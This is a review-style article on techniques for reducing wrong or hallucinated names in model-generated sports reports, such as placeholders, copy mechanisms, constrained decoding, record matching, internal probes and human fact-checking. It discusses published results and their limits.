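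Asking a language model to expand the names brings back the original problem of hallucinated names. *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (Vollmers, Zahera et al., 2025) describes using this method for entity linking, the task of connecting names in a text to database entries. One model marks the names in a sentence, Llama 3 expands them from the context, and a version of T5 writes the matching Wikipedia title for each. In the paper's example, "Angelina met her partner Brad and her father Jon in AK", the expansions are Angelina Jolie, Brad Pitt, Jon Voight and Alaska.

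The table shows F1 scores for the version that used a separate program, Flair, to mark the names:

| Test set | Without expansion | With expansion |
|---|---|---|
| KORE 50 (short texts, very ambiguous names) | 50.0 | 72.7 |
| AIDA (news) | 73.5 | 71.4 |
| MSNBC (news) | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Average of all eight sets | 56.2 | 62.0 |

The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but in this version expansion lowered the scores on two of the news collections. When T5 marked the names itself, all eight scores rose.

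Vollmers and colleagues call hallucination a critical problem in their system. Llama 3 sometimes expanded names that were not in the sentence, and the linking step sometimes produced titles that are not in Wikipedia. So they accepted an expansion only if the original name exactly matched a name already marked, and discarded any title missing from a dictionary of all Wikipedia titles. When they used Llama 3's expansions directly as the final answers, many were not in the dictionary.

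The dictionary removes invented names but not real names that belong to someone else. "Brad Pitt" is a valid title even if the sentence is about a plumber called Brad. The scores measure whether the system identified names correctly, but they do not count wrong expansions separately, and they leave out anyone who has no entry in the database. They would therefore leave out a first-time council candidate, whom a model seems especially likely to replace with somebody famous.

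### Placeholders

In placeholder generation, the model writes a slot and a program or a later step fills in the name. Researchers have long called this delexicalisation. They replaced values with slots in both the data and the training texts, trained a network on the result, and put the values back after generation. *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation* (2021) notes that the winners of several major competitions used delexicalisation. In one of these, the E2E NLG Challenge on restaurant descriptions, most of the trained systems replaced only the names of the restaurant and a nearby place. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) explains that these names are easy to take out and put back because they usually appear unchanged in the text.

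*Copy mechanism and tailored training for character-based data-to-text generation* (2019) lists weaknesses of the method. A program has to recognise the names and later return each to the right slot, and the words around a slot may not agree with the name in gender or number. For example, a sentence containing [PLAYER] might continue with "his" when the player is a woman. The method is even harder to apply in Finnish, because names take case endings.

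*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses general-purpose models to write the slots, without special training. Its method, SymGen, gives the model a JSON record and tells it to write a reference to a field, in double curly brackets, instead of the value. A program then replaces each reference with the content of the field, or with "undefined" if the field doesn't exist. For the Whitmore play, the model would write a reference to the shooter followed by "hit a three-pointer". If the field contains "C. Whitmore", the reader sees "C. Whitmore". The model doesn't have to write the name itself, so it has no occasion to expand "C." to "Christian".

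Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 RotoWire games. The references pointed to the right field 99.8% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. A simpler program searched the finished text for values from the data and linked every match. Its links were correct 35% and 46% of the time, respectively, partly because the same number can occur in many fields. These figures cover all references, including many to numbers, so the accuracy for names alone is unknown.

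In the data-to-text tests, up to 4% of outputs contained at least one "undefined". Like the missing mascots in the *Columbus Dispatch*, this is a visible gap that an editor can search for. It is harder to notice when a model refers to the wrong player's field, types a name as ordinary text instead of using a reference, or makes a false statement around a correct reference.

SymGen also had no clear advantage in a test where the model's recall might override the data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of 167 famous scientists, some with altered facts. GPT-3.5 then answered questions about each scientist using only the obituaries. With no sample texts in the prompt, 71.8% of the answers were correct for SymGen and 69.1% for ordinary generation. With two samples, the figures were 78.6% and 79.3%.

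The absence of unfilled placeholders in a text is weak evidence that its names are correct. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) reports that a placeholder system using six models left no slot unfilled in 1,200 texts, but its rate of recovering the correct entity was low with every model.

Hiding names from a model does not guarantee that it will leave them out. *Can Large Language Models do Analytical Reasoning?* (2024) reports that models given masked descriptions of basketball games sometimes answered with a team's name. In another failure, a model given only one description listed ten Detroit players with points that add up to 105, but gave the team's total as 97. A system that relies on placeholders should therefore also check for names outside them.

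#### Choosing the player in soccer commentary

A name placeholder is easy to fill when the record identifies the player, but soccer commentary systems often have only video. Their models write sentences with [PLAYER] and [TEAM] in place of names. *Towards Automatic Soccer Commentary Generation with Knowledge-Enhanced Visual Reasoning* (Jin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that fills these placeholders. Its system, GameSight, keeps a list of the 22 players on the field and updates it after each substitution. It also collects recent events, recognised faces, jersey numbers and shirt colours. A model with 7 billion parameters then processes the clip and chooses a player.

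This study measured names separately, on 2,305 clips from 49 matches:

| System | Correct player |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the clues as text but no video | 21.2% |
| GameSight's model before training | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% |
| GameSight's model after training | 71.1% |
| Three expert commentators, on five matches | 96.3% |

Training on worked examples accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy to 63.2%, and reinforcement learning added the rest. GameSight still chose the wrong player in 28.9% of clips. The chosen player was on the wrong team in 15.3% of clips and on the right team in the other 13.6%. These mistakes are hard for an editor to notice because the named player is normally someone who was on the field.

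The test was also simpler than a real broadcast because Jin and colleagues kept only sentences with a single player. In a second stage, GPT-4o rewrites the commentary and adds statistics. The researchers removed all names before comparing the finished text with human commentary, so the comparison could not detect new wrong names introduced by the rewriting.

The 71.1% measures how well GameSight recognises players in video, which is much harder than looking up a field in a log. Recognising players remains hard for newer models. *BasketTactics* (2026) asked models to identify basketball players from video and checked the names only when a model had picked out the right people on the court. All the names were correct in 56% of these answers for Gemini-3.8-Flash, 40% for GPT-5.6-Luna and 30% for Claude Sonnet 5. If a log with names exists, a program should fill the slots from it.

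### Copying and lists of permitted names

Copy mechanisms, such as the switch that Wiseman and colleagues built, were the main alternative to placeholders in trained networks. In a typical version, from *Factorising AMR generation through syntax* (2018), the network divides its attention among the input words, and each word's share is its probability of being copied. In a made-up example, copying has a weight of 0.9 and the network is about to name the shooter, with an attention of 0.6 on "Whitmore" and 0.4 on "VanVleet". Copying contributes 0.54 to the probability of "Whitmore" and 0.36 to that of "VanVleet". "Wood" is not in the input, so its probability cannot exceed 0.1. Copying therefore makes an imported name unlikely here but leaves a considerable chance of a misattributed one.

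*Be Concise and Precise* (2019) found that models with a copy mechanism did significantly better than models without one on descriptions that required words from the input facts, but it did not report name errors separately. Researchers disagreed about whether copying was better than placeholders. *A Graph-to-Sequence Model for AMR-to-Text Generation* (2018) preferred copying because placeholders need hand-written rules, while a network learns what to copy. *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation* argued that placeholders were still better for rare and unseen inputs, which would include the names of most local politicians. *Copy mechanism and tailored training for character-based data-to-text generation* tried to address that problem by copying names letter by letter, so that an unfamiliar name was no longer an unknown word.

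Someone who runs a current model can impose a stricter rule, by allowing only names from a list. Vollmers and colleagues describe an earlier system, GENRE, that restricts its output to Wikipedia titles in this way. A program stores the titles in a prefix tree, which shows for any beginning of a title which tokens may come next. At each step it sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

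new P(token) = P(token) / sum of P over all permitted tokens

In the earlier made-up example, "Christian" had a probability of 73% and "Cam" 27%. If the list contains Cam Whitmore but nobody called Christian, "Cam" rises to 100%, and the only permitted continuation is "Whitmore".

A list of everyone who played would still allow the model to write "Fred VanVleet" or "Jalen Green". The program must also detect when a name is about to begin, for instance because the model has opened a marked slot. If the right player is missing from the list, the model has to write another player's name, unless the list includes a neutral phrase such as "a Houston player". GENRE's task was entity linking, and no published test appears to measure how much this restriction reduces wrong names in data-to-text generation.

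### Instructions and empty fields

Telling a model to use only the supplied data is easy, but it is not enough to prevent name errors. The Aberdeen basketball prompt included this instruction, and the two models still made hundreds of them. The instruction may have reduced the number, but the study did not test a prompt without it. Llama also failed to follow more specific instructions, calculating players' points after being told not to and missing the required length of 450 words.

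Kochelka and colleagues used a more detailed prompt, which told the models not to infer or embellish anything and to keep the names of people and organisations in their original form. Large models rarely wrote a wrong entity under these instructions, but all the records were short and complete, and there was again no comparison without the instructions. The prompt also told the models not to omit any fact, which makes sense for a complete record. For an incomplete one, it would be sensible to add instructions for handling gaps, such as "Print abbreviated names exactly as they appear" and "If a name is missing, refer to the person by role". Nobody appears to have tested these suggestions on names.

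The output format can contradict the instructions. *Moneyball with LLMs* (2025) had models extract player statistics from basketball commentary and enter zeros for any player whose figures could not be inferred. A reader of the result cannot tell a player who scored nothing from one whose points are unknown. A required text field for a name causes a similar problem, because the model has to put something in it.

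A better output format lets the name field be empty and has a second field for the reason, such as "not in record". A program can then use a sentence with the player's name if there is one, and otherwise a sentence such as "Houston hit a three-pointer". The *PhantomFill* test suggests that the format matters, but a model can still put a guess in an optional field.

### Training on lists of names

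Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, tried to teach models to stay within the supplied text by training them on an artificial task. They generated 100,000 lists of random names and had the model return, for example, the first five people on a list whose first name began with E. Any returned name that was not on the list was a hallucination, which a program could easily detect.

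The researchers used two models, Orca and Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters each. Before training, the models gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their answers contained only names from the list. The researchers left the models' weights unchanged and trained a sequence of numbers that they attached to the system message, the general instructions a model receives before the user's request. The training had two equal objectives, to produce the right names and to keep the model's answers to 50,000 ordinary prompts unchanged.

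They then tested the models on answering search queries, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports, with GPT-4 as the judge of whether each output contained unsupported information:

| What they trained | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| System message, names and ordinary prompts | 18.3% | 33.4% |
| All the weights, names and ordinary prompts | 31.5% | 33.7% |
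| All the weights, names only | 31.3% | 58.2% |

Training all the weights could make hallucination much worse. The researchers suspected that the models had learned accidental features of the exercise. For example, correct lists never contained a line break, so a model might learn to avoid line breaks everywhere and stop before answering.

The study measured wrong names only in the artificial task. For clinical reports, it counted entities that were not in the conversation between doctor and patient, using medical software that could mistake part of a word for an entity, such as "rib" in "prescribe". With the trained system message, the count fell from 9.9 to 8.0 per report for Orca and from 9.4 to 6.3 for Vicuna. The paper gives Vicuna's reduction as 36.5%, but its counts imply about a third. Vicuna also wrote 15% fewer entities that were in the conversation, so some of its improvement came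 from writing less. Both models are long out of date, and current ones may gain less from this kind of training.

### Matching every name against the record

After generation, a program can list the names in a draft and look for each one in the record. The result depends on what counts as a match. Suppose the record is the entry "C. Whitmore makes 3-pt jump shot from 23 ft (assist by F. VanVleet)", and the draft says that Christian Wood hit the shot. The table compares three simple rules on this draft and four alternatives:

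| Shooter named in the draft | Correct? | Exact match | Surname match | Initial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Whitmore | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Cam Whitmore | Yes | Flags | Accepts | Accepts |
| Carl Whitmore | No | Flags | Accepts | Accepts |
| Christian Wood | No | Flags | Flags | Accepts |
| F. VanVleet | No | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

When the data gives only "C. Whitmore", exact matching catches "Christian Wood" but also flags "Cam Whitmore", so an editor would have to check every correct expansion. Matching surnames avoids that false alarm and still catches Wood, but misses "Carl Whitmore". Matching initials alone is nearly useless, since "Christian" and "Cam" start with the same letter. Requiring both the surname and the initial gives the same results here as the surname alone. To separate Cam from Carl, the program has to replace "C. Whitmore" with the full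 name from the squad list and then require an exact match.

Even then, the program would accept VanVleet as the shooter. These rules all check only whether a name is in the record, and a misattributed name is in the record by definition. Qwen's other mistake in the same game, writing "Jalen Green" instead of Whitmore, would also pass once the program had expanded the names in the whole log.

To catch such an error, a checker must turn the sentence into a claim, such as "shooter: VanVleet; shot: three-pointer; time: 0:02", find the matching play and compare the roles. This is easy if the draft gives the time and the log has separate fields for the shooter and the passer. It is much harder if the draft says only "VanVleet added a three-pointer late in the quarter", because he may have made another three-pointer that fits that description.

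Lenient matching can also let invented names through. *STAGE* (2026), a project on turning reports into JSON, uses a program to check that every value in the JSON comes from a table in the report. If the program cannot find the whole value, it accepts the value as long as each word occurs somewhere in the table. The paper describes the result as a strong guarantee that the table explicitly supports the values, but the guarantee is weaker for personal names. The program would accept a combination of two players' names, such as "Linda Rajahuhta", if both players were in the table.

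### Probes that run while the model writes

Checking for a name in the record requires the record. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead looked for signs inside the model that it was making something up. They had several models write long answers full of names, dates and references. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then labelled each of these entities as supported or not. From the labels, the researchers trained a probe that gives each token a score as the model writes it:

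score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers inside the model at that token, w and b are the parameters the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a whole name is the highest score of any of its tokens. This suits "Christian Wood", where the mistake might show only at the surname.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, meaning that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen supported one. A version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the best measure based on the model's uncertainty. At a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms, the better probe found 72% of the hallucinated entities.

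That may be too many false alarms for an editor. If a match report contained 40 names and five were wrong, a probe with these rates would flag three or four of the wrong names and three or four of the right ones. The labels were also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. In a separate test, Claude found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

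Obeso and colleagues did not report names separately from dates and references. Their probe also checks entities against facts about the world, and they did not design it to detect text that contradicts a supplied source. They acknowledge that many errors falsely link real entities, so there is no single made-up item to find. Christian Wood is a real player who once played for Houston, so the probe might well not flag him. It seems better suited to finding an invented spokeswoman. An earlier kind of probe, which they attribute to CH-Wang and colleagues (2024), looks for conflicts with a source document and might suit match reports better.

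A system can also stop the model when a score is too high and print "I don't know" instead. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing hallucination meant losing about half of the correct answers. Less might be lost in a match report, where the system could replace a doubtful name with "a Houston player" and keep the rest of the sentence, though the researchers did not try this.

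A probe trained on one model works almost as well on text written by another, so an editor could run a draft from a commercial model through an open model and read the probe's scores.

### Choosing the most consistent draft

Another approach is to generate several drafts and publish the one that best agrees with the source. Sarfati, Yerushalmy and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Factually Consistent Sport Highlights Narrations*, tested this at Amazon on Premier League highlights. They gave GPT-3 a one-line description of each event and a transcript of the television commentary from around that time. It wrote about 14 short narratives for each of 143 plays.

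Before the narratives were checked, a program used edit distance to match every player and club name in the source and the narratives to a list of full names, then replaced each with its full version. This prevented the checker from treating a harmless expansion or nickname as an error. A second model then estimated the probability that the source implied each narrative, and the system chose the narrative with the highest probability.

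GPT-3 wrote several narratives for each of 143 plays, and 68% of the narratives were consistent with the source. Choosing the top-scoring narrative for each play raised this to 80% when an existing checking model did the scoring, and to 92% after the researchers trained that model on their own annotations. Choosing could not help with two of the plays, because none of their narratives were consistent. The researchers did not count name errors separately.

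Replacing the names beforehand may also hide errors. If the program always chooses the nearest listed name, it replaces a player who isn't on the list with one who is, and the checker never sees what the model wrote. The paper does not explain whether the program rejected names that were too different from every name on the list.

Sarfati and colleagues considered the results far from good enough for real use. They calculated that if a stricter system accepted only a quarter of the consistent narratives, and almost none of the others, the chance of accepting any one draft would be about 0.68 × 0.25, or 17%. GPT-3 would therefore have to write about six drafts to get one accepted. They wanted 99% of the narratives accepted by such a system to be consistent, but their best model reached only 87%.

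### Human review

*Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes careful fact-checking by people as the most reliable way to assess a generated text. For the competition that followed, Thomson and Reiter had the same three annotators mark all 90 basketball texts, which gave them a common standard for measuring automatic methods. Annotators like these can mark names separately and recognise misattributed names, but they have to know the sport and read the data.

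Manual checking is slow. One qualified annotator withdrew from the Aberdeen basketball study because of the time required, and checking a report that closely could take longer than writing it. Each report also needs more than one annotator, since annotators working alone miss some errors.

Linking generated text to its source data can speed up checking for errors. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to decide whether summaries of basketball games contained an error. In some summaries, readers could point at a value to see which field it came from. With these links, they decided in 20% less time on average and felt more confident, but they were no better at finding errors.

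The researchers in that experiment planted one wrong number in each faulty summary, within two units of the correct value, so they did not test wrong names. A link to the log might help more with names, because an editor who pointed at "VanVleet" would see "assist by F. VanVleet" beside the sentence about his shot. If the model had typed "Christian Wood" as ordinary text, the name would have no link, and the editor could treat every unlinked name as suspect.
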